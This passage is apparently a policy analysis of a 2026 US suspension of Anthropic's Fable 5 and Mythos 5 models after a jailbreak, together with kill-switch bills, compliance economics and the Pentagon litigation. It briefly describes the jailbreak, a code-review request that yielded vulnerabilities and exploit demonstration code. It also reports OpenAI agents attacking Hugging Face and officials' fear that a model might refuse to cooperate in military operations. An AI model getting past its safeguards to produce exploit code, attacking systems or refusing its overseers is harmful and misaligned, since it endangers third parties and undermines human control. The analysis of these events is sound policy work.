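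Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, which the letter did not cover, but these were not always good enough. A writer at ServeTheHome, a site about server hardware, had been making solid progress on a development project with Fable 5 but had to stop because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it. Businesses also had to find out where they were using a suspended model. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for indirect connections, such as a sales tool that calls the model in the background or software that automatically adopts the newest version. The firm also advised them to record when access ended and what replaced it, and warned them to check their contracts and validation rules before switching to a substitute. A bank that has spent months validating one model for a task, for example, may not be allowed to switch to another the same day.

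Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model in its second year would do much more damage.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Lutnick's letter said officials were concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or another country of concern might use the models, Reuters reported. The letter gave no evidence for this. Sacks drew the connection with the jailbreak, arguing that Fable 5 is Mythos with guardrails, so anyone who gets past them has advanced hacking capabilities. Citing unnamed sources, Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish the basis for the suspicion (relayed in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

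Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the results trivial. According to its statement of 12 June, the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific body of code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw, which the statement did not mention. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, Opus 4.8, the model to which Anthropic sent its customers during the suspension, could also do what had alarmed the government.

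Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

These tests show what the jailbreak had produced, but the officials were also worried about what it might produce. A harmless result on one body of code is weak evidence that the jailbreak would be harmless on a harder target. Anthropic's answer is that its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a small breach only lets through more of those. A really dangerous breach would be a universal jailbreak, which opens a whole class of harmful behaviour, and nobody had found one in Fable 5. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's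 testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler had said that Commerce assesses models there.

Based on the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular jailbreak. But that evidence is one-sided, because Anthropic published its tests and the government did not, and the public learned of CAISI's verdict from Anthropic. Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so the officials had reason to worry about one.

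### Getting the models back

The letter didn't say what would get the controls lifted, so the two sides had to negotiate a test. Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials and the National Cyber Director the next day. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. One obstacle was a reported demand for guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can provide. According to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, which people familiar with the talks thought had helped.

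The technical remedy was a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so the restored Fable 5 is slightly less convenient to use than it was before the suspension.

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had weaker safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in the United States. This sequence makes sense if the danger depends on who uses a model, because Commerce could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide from 1 July.

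In the letter that lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, also of Reuters, report that the department reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The first condition has no obvious limit, so the lifting of the controls was provisional. A dispute over one jailbreak had also given the government a role in future releases.

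Anthropic's own list of promises is longer and includes early access for officials to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for government research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate jailbreaks by how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they require and how easily others could find them. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A government could use such a scale to decide when to act, but it would need to check the scale because it would be written largely by companies the government may have to shut down.

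### The effect on OpenAI and on US allies

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would first release GPT-5.6 as a preview to government-approved partners only, then more widely in the following weeks. The administration had asked for this without sending a letter. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

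OpenAI may have agreed because it had just seen its main rival lose its best models for two weeks. A person familiar with the June letter had told Axios that the letter had created a licensing regime in practice, because no company would now defy the White House. Kessler made a similar point in July, when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models. But OpenAI might have agreed anyway to a request under the president's 2 June order, which set up voluntary sharing of models before release.

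Abroad, the suspension strengthened the case for relying less on American technology. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, which quotes him, points out that a week before the letter, the president had insisted in a memorandum that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which US forces depend. Yet the government then made Anthropic cut off allies that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

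In the United States, people who want more regulation and people who want less both criticised the procedure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours regulation, said officials should not make such decisions impulsively or out of political favouritism, as AFP reported in Japan Today. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought a functioning administration would simply have asked for more tests or safeguards before the release. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Among those who want less regulation, the AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the government's reaction.

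The June case is a poor guide to harder ones. The government faced a single American company that had not released its weights, had filed confidentially to go public, and obeyed within hours. The case does not show how several operators would behave if they could refuse together, or what would have happened if thousands of people had already downloaded the model. There is also no public evidence that the shutdown prevented an attack.

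### Preparing for a shutdown

Anthropic had to make most of its decisions in one evening, but an operator can make many of them in advance and rehearse them. A useful rehearsal would start with an order arriving outside office hours. Staff would have to find someone with the authority to act on it, confirm that it is genuine, list every service and reseller that offers the model, switch them off on a test system and check whether customers reach the substitute. They would then have to restore everything, the step people most easily forget to practise.

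OpenAI has a rule for a related emergency, which it adopted after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. When its monitoring system reports dangerous behaviour by an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The default is therefore to pause, whereas on 12 June the models kept running until somebody decided to stop them. OpenAI eventually wants the most severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically. It designed this procedure for its own agents, but staff who have used it should also find a government order easier to carry out.

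H.R. 9917, the AI kill switch bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their models down and would give CISA 180 days to publish voluntary standards for doing so. The bill itself would not require rehearsals, so unless the Secretary's rules added a test, a company could comply with a procedure that nobody had ever run.

Partial limits need preparation too. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells a switch that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. None of these settings would have separated foreign users from Americans in June, but limiting a function may often be easier than sorting users. The June dispute ended with such a limit, a filter against one technique. A cruder version on the first afternoon might have avoided the shutdown if officials had been willing to trust it.

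A fallback model has to be outside the order and good enough for the work. Moving from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 would have been useless, since the order named both. An older model from the same developer is the easiest substitute, but it would also become unavailable if the government acted against the whole company. A second developer's model protects against this but requires testing and maintaining two systems. The substitute also needs spare computing capacity, because every customer of the suspended model may switch to it at once.

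An order could exempt hospitals, power companies and other essential services. H.R. 9917 only requires the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk that a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure. In Britain, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers gain last-resort powers to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put it forward with the support of the campaign group Control AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The danger of disruption is clearer in the British proposal. Closing a data centre could take down hospital records and payment systems unrelated to the dangerous model, so ministers would do better to try shutting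 down the AI system first.

Exemptions weaken a suspension because each one leaves the model running somewhere, and every operator has a reason to call its customers essential. It would help to name the exempt services before any emergency, allow them only the functions they need, and end the exemption once a substitute works. In June the cyber defenders in effect received an exemption, but only after two weeks.

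### The switch as a target

Anything that can stop a model quickly can also cause an outage. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this charge in its title. A hostile state or blackmailer who gained control of the switch could turn off a model in every hospital and bank that uses it, at the most damaging time. A convincing forged order might let an attacker do this without breaking in. Attackers have more to gain from stopping a model when essential services depend on it more.

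Much of this risk exists already. Anthropic shut down two models in an evening, though no law required it to have a switch, and every hosted service has administrators who can turn it off. A law creates a new target mainly when it gives somebody outside the company direct control. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary would send an order and the company's own staff would carry it out, so an attacker would still have to break into the company or deceive it.

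Ordinary security measures help protect against both. The company can require two people to approve a shutdown and can confirm an order through a contact it already has. It can give each service or region its own controls, so that one stolen password does not stop everything, and keep those controls on a network that neither the model nor its agents can reach. Extra approvals take time, which may be short in a real emergency. One compromise is to let one person impose a brief pause but require a second person's approval for anything longer or wider.

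Chips that work only with a valid licence, which the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024, are more exposed because they would stop by default. An attacker could cause an outage by preventing the licences from being renewed. The centre accepts that existing versions would need hardening against sophisticated attacks. The objection is therefore stronger against remote control of hardware than against requiring companies to keep their own switches working. In either case, a false shutdown does harm for as long as the model stays off, which is another reason to preserve the weights and practise the restart.

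## What makes a single operator comply

Anthropic called the June order a misunderstanding, MeriTalk reported, but obeyed it the same evening. Economists would say it obeyed because of the consequences it would have faced otherwise. Their theory also gives a rough idea of how large a penalty must be to secure compliance, and the fines in current proposals may be too small for the biggest AI companies.

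### The deterrence condition

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and resources in some other way. Offenders may have the same motives as other people but stand to gain or lose different amounts. Becker meant his theory to cover all violations, including tax evasion and traffic offences, so it extends easily to a company that ignores a withdrawal order.

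He writes the expected utility of an offence as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is how much the offender values a given sum. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this reduces to Y − p × f, so the offence pays if the income exceeds the expected punishment. An operator also has things to lose besides the fine. It should therefore comply when

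G < p × F + L

- **G** is the gain from keeping the model on for one more day. This is the profit the operator would lose by switching off, so it excludes the cost of running the model and any profit from customers who would move to the operator's other models.
- **p** is the probability that the operator eventually pays a penalty for that day. The government has to notice the breach, prove it and win any appeal.
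- **F** is the penalty for that day.
- **L** is the other losses the operator expects, such as contracts, licences, investors and its managers' freedom. Each is multiplied by its own probability and spread over the days of defiance.

If a public service defies an order, officials can easily find out by opening the app and checking whether the model responds. They may have almost no chance of detecting a hidden copy, and then even a large fine does little to deter the operator. A 1% chance of paying a $20 million fine is an expected cost of only $200,000.

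Doubling the probability of a fine has the same effect as doubling its size on an operator that is indifferent to risk. Becker shows that an operator that dislikes risk responds more to a larger fine, while one that likes risk responds more to a higher probability. An established company with a lot to lose probably dislikes risk. A start-up close to bankruptcy may act as if it likes risk, because it cannot pay more than it owns and so loses nothing extra if the fine exceeds that amount.

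Large fines and few investigations would be the cheapest policy, since investigators and courts cost money. But Becker warns that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very harsh. A judge might well hesitate to ruin an AI company over a jailbreak whose seriousness experts dispute. In that case, raising F would lower p.

### Twenty million dollars a day

The maximum fine in H.R. 9917, the AI kill switch bill, is $20 million a day. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. That is about $178 million a day, and the maximum fine would be about 11% of it. If a single model brought in more than that share, Anthropic could pay the fine every day from that model's revenue and have some left.

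The table shows the daily profit, rather than revenue, from one model at such a company, in millions of dollars, for several invented shares and profit margins.

| Model's share of company revenue | Daily revenue | Profit at a 25% margin | Profit at a 50% margin | Profit at a 75% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 19.6 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| 25% | 44.5 | 11.1 | 22.3 | 33.4 |
| 50% | 89.0 | 22.3 | 44.5 | 66.8 |

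The profit exceeds $20 million in five of the nine cases. The higher margins may be more realistic, because the company has already paid for training and would save only the daily running costs by switching the model off. However, some customers would stay and use an older model, as Anthropic hoped in June. If the company kept half the profit in the 25% row this way, the gain from defiance at a 75% margin would fall from $33.4 million to $16.7 million, which is less than the fine. An order against one model is therefore much easier to enforce than an order against everything a company sells.

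These figures assume the company is certain to pay the maximum. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of paying nothing, the expected fine is $10 million, less than 6% of its revenue.

A fixed fine also burdens small companies more than large ones. The smallest operator that H.R. 9917 would cover earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum daily fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. The fine would ruin that company, but the largest companies, which are likely to run the most capable models, may be able to afford it. The EU AI Act avoids this problem by capping fines at 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with $65 billion in turnover, the cap is $1.95 billion, equal to 98 days of the maximum fine under H.R. 9917. A daily fine would work better across companies of every size if governments set it as a share of the revenue from the forbidden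 model.

### Losses beyond the fine

If a fine does not exceed what an operator gains by disobeying, the operator's other losses have to make up the difference. Anthropic had already suffered some of these losses before June. The Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk, and it had lost federal customers. MeriTalk reported that President Trump ordered agencies to cut ties with the company after it refused to allow the use of its systems for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic still obeyed the June order, although the government had lost part of its leverage because those customers had already left.

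The most obvious reason to comply is the risk of prison, up to 20 years for a wilful breach of the export-control law. Becker counts the cost of prison as the earnings a person loses plus the value they place on their freedom. The cost of a given sentence is therefore higher for someone who could earn more outside, and exceptionally high for the head of a large AI company. Managers must also serve a prison sentence themselves, whereas the company can pay a fine out of revenue.

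Investors may matter almost as much, especially to a company preparing to go public, which Anthropic was doing. If defiance lowered the value of a $500 billion company by just 1%, its owners would lose $5 billion, as much as 250 days of the maximum fine. Defiance would also reduce the revenue it was meant to protect, because business customers would reconsider. A bank, for example, is unlikely to keep using a model that its supplier has no legal right to offer.

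All of this applies less strongly to a small private company that runs a licensed copy on its own machines. It may have no federal contracts, no outside investors and no public profile. Its managers can still fear prosecution, but only if they think somebody will check, so the probability of detection matters most.

### One fine and many paper mills

Nobody has tested these predictions on AI companies, but there is good evidence from older industries. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills under 23 regulatory authorities. The mills had to report their discharges every month, so the researchers could see violations that no regulator had punished. Between 1988 and 1996 the authorities imposed 24 fines for the two pollutants in the study, averaging $48,000 each.

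The researchers estimated how much a fine on any mill in a jurisdiction changed each mill's chance of exceeding its limits over the following year. One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two thirds. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. The effect seemed to fall by more than half in the second year, when it was no longer statistically significant. The 44 formal orders and notices that carried no financial penalty had no detectable effect.

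The fines were too small to explain so large a response. The mills recorded 423 violations, and the fines came to only about $2,700 per violation. Shimshack and Ward suggest that mills may also fear bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator. In their account, a mill also learns from a neighbour's fine that the regulator is willing to act, and so raises its own estimate of p. A government that had never fined an AI operator might therefore gain far more from its first successful case than the money it collected.

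The size of this effect may not carry over to AI. The authorities did not fine mills at random, and if they acted after unusually bad periods, some of the improvement could have come anyway. Violations were also rare, with just over 2% of mills breaking their limits in an average month. A mill could usually comply by maintaining its equipment better or producing a little less, whereas an AI company might have to give up its best-selling product.

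Honest reporting was also essential. Employees who falsified a mill's reports risked prison, and the researchers found no sign that mills reported different discharges when an inspector was present. An operator that secretly keeps a model running does not report that the model is still in use.

### Fair procedure

Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale Law School, argues that fear of punishment only partly explains why people obey. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, emphasise two other reasons, a sense of obligation to obey the authorities and trust in them. Both depend on whether people think the authorities act fairly, and that judgement depends only partly on whether they like the result.

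Tyler's theory lists six elements of a fair procedure: a chance to state one's case, consistent treatment, impartial officials, decisions based on accurate information, a way to correct mistakes, and respect. The June order did poorly on several of these. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and it asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It obeyed without such a process, which suggests that an exposed company will comply with an unfair order if the penalties are serious enough.

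Most of the support for Tyler's theory comes from policing, including studies of Chicago residents, people arrested for domestic violence in Milwaukee and Australian drunk drivers. Rorie, Simpson and colleagues found much weaker support when they surveyed American businesses for *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*. In 2008 and 2009 they wrote to thousands of people with environmental responsibilities at companies of all sizes, and 717 took part. They offered each participant three short stories in which a manager either broke the law or did more than it required, and asked how likely the participant would be to act the same way. This produced 1,465 usable answers.

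Beliefs about fairness and the authority of the law predicted very little across the stories as a whole. They mattered in one story that resembles a withdrawal order, in which a manager ignores an official order to comply. People who thought one should obey a law even when it conflicts with one's own sense of right were less willing to ignore the order. People were also less willing when they thought informal consequences were more likely, but the perceived chance of legal penalties made no clear difference. They were more willing to ignore the order if a supervisor in the story had asked the manager to do so, which suggests that an AI company's compliance depends a lot on its chief executive.

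This is a weak test of Tyler's theory. Only about 12% of the people who could be reached responded, and they said what they would do in a hypothetical case. They were also asked how much they valued fair treatment, whereas Tyler's theory is mainly about how the authorities have treated people. Rorie and colleagues did find that fairness mattered when managers had direct contact with regulators. Large AI developers talk to officials constantly, but they also face the strongest penalties, so fair treatment would be less useful with them than with the many small operators that the government cannot watch. Few of those small operators ever meet a regulator.

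### Asking firms before enforcing a rule

Governments can create such contact by asking companies about a rule before it takes effect. Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, tested this in Vietnam with a draft regulation on hazardous chemicals. They randomly divided 1,200 firms around Hanoi into three groups. A control group of 388 firms saw a general video about the national chamber of commerce, which has close ties to the government. Another 295 firms received the draft and saw a video explaining its main requirements. The remaining 517 got the same information and were also invited to comment.

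About 13 months later the chamber offered every firm a free visit from a chemical-safety auditor, and 830 firms took part in the second round. Firms invited to comment were about nine percentage points more likely than the control group to let the auditor onto the factory floor. Firms given only information were no more likely than the control group to do so. The invited firms met 42% of the requirements that applied to them, compared with 36% in the control group, counting firms that refused access as meeting none.

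That last assumption matters because 38% of the firms in the second round refused, and some of them may have had safe factories. The compliance scores also depended on the auditors' judgement, and the researchers had not planned to measure access as an outcome. But firms were assigned at random, so the difference in access is fairly convincing evidence that consultation made them more cooperative.

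Being invited to comment seems to have been enough to raise compliance, whether or not firms got the rule changed. Of the invited firms, 72% offered nothing specific enough to be useful, and the effect on compliance was slightly larger when Malesky and Taussig excluded the firms that made useful comments. The share of invited firms that thought officials understood businesses like theirs also rose by 24 percentage points, compared with 17 among the other firms.

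A government can consult in advance on the standards and tests that a later order would apply, since it cannot hold a consultation during an emergency. H.R. 9917 leaves little time for this because the department's rules would be due 90 days after the bill became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Small operators most need to be invited, because large developers will make their views known anyway. An improvement of six percentage points would not persuade a company to give up $30 million a day, but it could matter for a business that is deciding whether to bother switching to another model and would lose little by doing so.

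### Making compliance worth more

Besides penalizing defiance, a government can reduce what an operator loses by complying. The simplest way is to define how a suspended model can return to the market. An operator that knows which tests its model must pass, and how soon officials must decide, can estimate the cost of obeying. If the model earns $33.4 million a day in profit, a 19-day suspension costs about $635 million, while an indefinite one might cost $12 billion in the first year. The promise of a return also discourages defiance, because the government can refuse it to any operator that defied the order. This requires little of the government, provided that the operator believes the promise.

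A company that switches off a model at once may be sued by customers whose contracts promised uninterrupted service, or by shareholders who think it should have fought the order. A law could protect operators from such claims only if they comply by a short deadline. The protection should cover only the shutdown itself. If it also covered harm the model had already caused, a developer could escape responsibility for a dangerous product by withdrawing it promptly.

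Direct compensation is the most expensive option. In the example above, the operator earns $33.4 million a day from its model and is certain to be fined $20 million a day. If it had no other losses from defying the order, the government would have to pay it at least $13.4 million a day to make compliance the better choice. Governments have compensated companies for the forced closure of lawful businesses. Germany shortened the lives of its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and ten years later it agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion. American law requires less compensation when the government is preventing harm. When Kansas banned alcohol in the 1880s, the Supreme Court held that the state did not have to compensate a brewer for the lost value of his brewery.

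The main objection to compensation is that it rewards dangerous products. A developer that expects the government to cover its lost profits has less reason to spend months testing a model before release. It can start earning profits sooner by skipping those tests, and taxpayers will replace the lost profits if the model turns out to be unsafe. The developer also knows far more than the government about what the model would have earned, and has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

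Attaching conditions to compensation can reduce this problem. The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for poultry it orders them to destroy because of bird flu, but not for birds that have already died of the disease, so farmers gain by reporting an outbreak early. Large farms also need an approved biosecurity plan to qualify. An AI scheme could similarly pay only developers that had followed the testing rules and reported the danger themselves, and it could pay less than the full lost profit so that developers still lost money from a withdrawal.

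It is hard to justify compensating a developer for lost profits when the order was correct. The case for compensation is much stronger when a court later finds that the government had no good reason to act. Compensation would then also discourage officials from issuing careless orders, which currently impose losses on the operator and its customers. But officials may hesitate to act against a model that really is dangerous if they fear the government will owe hundreds of millions of dollars.

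The objection is weakest for businesses that only run somebody else's model. They did not create the danger, and paying for their move to a substitute would not encourage anyone to build a worse model. The payments would also be smaller, because they would cover the cost of switching and not an AI company's profits. A government could pay these businesses to disable their copies, much as some governments pay people who hand in weapons, and recover the money from the developer if the developer had been negligent.

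## When operators resist together

An operator that weighs a fine against its profits also has to guess what the other operators will do, because refusal is safer when many refuse. Economists have modeled this problem in currency crises and revolutions, and their model gives a rough condition for when a group will resist. Related work shows how a government can break up a group while conceding little, by offering its members different terms.

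### The regime-change game

In 1998 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin modelled an attack on a currency. Speculators who sell the currency profit only if enough others also sell to make the central bank stop defending the exchange rate. George-Marios Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan extended the model in 2006 and 2007 to games of regime change. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) describes the standard version, in which citizens decide simultaneously whether to join an attempt to overthrow their government. The "regime" can also be a withdrawal order that operators may defy.

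Suppose refusal succeeds if the share of operators that refuse reaches s. For a strong government, s is high because it can punish many operators before it has to give in. Each operator that refuses gains b if refusal succeeds and loses c if it fails. An operator that complies gets zero either way.

*Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (2019) describes three cases in which everyone knows s. When s is below zero, the order collapses whatever the operators do, so they all refuse. When s is above 1, the order survives even if they all refuse, so they all comply. In between, the result depends on what they expect of one another. If s is 0.4, for example, an operator that expects everyone else to refuse gains b by joining them, while one that expects everyone else to comply loses c by refusing alone. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, and the theory doesn't determine which outcome will occur.

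Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that a little uncertainty can determine which outcome occurs. Suppose each operator has a slightly inaccurate estimate of s, from its own lawyers and contacts, and refuses if the estimate is below some cutoff. An operator whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff knows that those with lower estimates will refuse and those with higher ones will comply. It doesn't know how its estimate ranks among the others, so it considers every share of refusers, from none to all, equally likely. It therefore puts the chance that the share reaches s at 1 − s, which is 60% if s is 0.4.

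On average this operator would gain b × (1 − s) from a success and lose c × s from a failure. The two are equal when

s = b / (b + c)

Operators refuse when s is below this threshold and comply when it is above. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) has the same result in different notation. An attacker gains 1 − r if the attack succeeds and loses r if it fails, and the regime falls when its strength is at most 1 − r.

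If b and c are both 1, the threshold is 0.5. If c rises to 3, the threshold falls to 0.25. A government that would give in once 40% of operators refused would face a revolt in the first case and obedience in the second, even though it could punish no more companies in the second case than in the first. Each further increase in the penalty lowers the threshold by less, and c must reach 9 to bring it down to 0.1.

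The rule also works for small groups. When b and c are both 1, the eight domestic operators in the earlier example all refuse if four refusals are enough to defeat the order, are indifferent if it takes five, and comply if it takes six. When c is 3, they refuse only if two refusals are enough.

### Where the model fits badly

The clear threshold depends on operators relying mostly on private information. AI companies are few, read the same news and employ people who know one another. If public evidence about the government's strength is much better than anyone's private estimate, both outcomes become possible again. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan found in 2006 that a government's own attempts to discourage an attack can also make both outcomes possible, because the players read those attempts as a sign of how strong it is. If a government suddenly doubled its fines, for example, operators might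 conclude that officials are worried.

The government can also benefit from public information. If an order survives one wave of refusals, a second is less likely, because the operators learn that the government is not as weak as some of them thought. *Informational Puts* (2024) shows that a well-designed policy of releasing information can keep players from attacking unless they already think the regime is so weak that attacking is their best choice whatever the others do. When some operators start to waver during a withdrawal, officials might publish how many others have complied, though this would help only if the operators believed the figure.

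The size of an operator also matters. Corsetti, Dasgupta, Morris and Shin found in 2004 that smaller traders sell more aggressively in a currency attack when a very large trader, such as George Soros, is in the market. A leading developer that refused an order could similarly encourage dozens of smaller operators that would never have refused first.

The gain from refusing is probably smaller than it looks, because operators that complied usually get their models back too when a court strikes down an order or the government abandons it. So b is only what a refuser gains beyond what the others do, mainly its revenue during the dispute. If b is 0.2 and the loss from failure is 1, the threshold is about 0.17, and an operator may prefer to let another operator take the risk.

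Nobody has measured b, c or s for AI operators. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* adapts the model so that researchers can estimate it from data, but the data are about coups. The model is more useful for showing which changes make joint resistance more likely than for predicting whether a particular group will resist.

### Dividing a group with unequal offers

A government can also reward operators for complying, with money, an early date for returning to the market or a longer transition. If operators gain more from holding out when others do too, the government can reliably secure compliance with the smallest total reward by offering identical operators different amounts. Ilya Segal (2003) showed this for contracts in which one party's deal affects the others, and Eyal Winter (2004) for workers whose efforts reinforce one another. Eric Posner, Kathryn Spier and Adrian Vermeule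 (2010) collected examples of the tactic from fields including labour law, litigation and imperial rule.

Suppose there are three operators. Holding out is worth 9 to each if all three do it, 5 to each if two do, and nothing to one that does it alone. The government first offers 9 to operator A, which accepts because it could get no more by holding out. Operator B now knows that at most two operators can hold out, so it accepts 5. Operator C is then alone and settles for nothing, which brings the government's total to 14.

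| Offers to A, B and C | Total cost | Could all three still hold out? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 5, 5, 5 | 15 | Yes |
| 9, 9, 9 | 27 | No |
| 9, 5, 0 | 14 | No |

The table assumes that an operator accepts an offer when accepting and holding out are equally good. Equal offers of 5 cost more than the unequal ones and may still fail, because three operators that trust one another would rather have 9 each. Offering nothing works if each operator expects the others to give in, but a government that needs to withdraw a dangerous model can't rely on that.

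The plan requires B to know that A has accepted and cannot change its mind. But once the first deal is public, B can see that A received 9 and ask why it should take 5. Together, the operators give up 27 and receive 14, so all three could do better by agreeing to reject separate deals. If each insisted on a clause entitling it to the best terms anyone received, the cost would return to 27.

Unequal treatment may also be illegal. American courts expect an agency to explain why it treats similar companies differently, and equal treatment is a general principle of EU law. A judge is unlikely to accept isolating one company as a reason for paying another more. Such treatment would also lack the consistency that Tyler's research on fair procedure associates with willing obedience.

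Competition authorities have a good answer to part of this objection. In many countries, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape its fine, while those that confess later get smaller reductions or none. The results are unequal, but the rule is public and any member could have come first. A withdrawal scheme could likewise give the best terms to the first operator that switches off its system and proves it. Large companies with lawyers would probably come first, so small operators might need a separate scheme.

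### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The closest thing to a test of joint resistance among AI companies began with a contract, before the June order. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Every AI company that wanted to sell to the Pentagon therefore faced the same demand. Anthropic, which had an agreement worth up to $200 million, gave up most of its usage restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

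At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its model without the restrictions. He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised these concerns. Anthropic refused but offered to help the department move to another supplier.

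On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

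The government had used two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but they disagreed about almost everything else.

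| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Procedural faults | Serious enough to help invalidate the designation | Harmless |
| Reason for the government's action | Punishing Anthropic for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
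| Result | Anthropic won, with a permanent injunction | The designation stands |

Lin found that officials wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic. The government had already conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with the company. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, whatever its developer intended. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

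Lin's judgment suggests that a court will protect a company from punishment for its opinions, but the Washington ruling suggests that the government can sometimes exclude the same company on the same facts under a broader law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had to win only once to put contractors that use Anthropic's models at risk.

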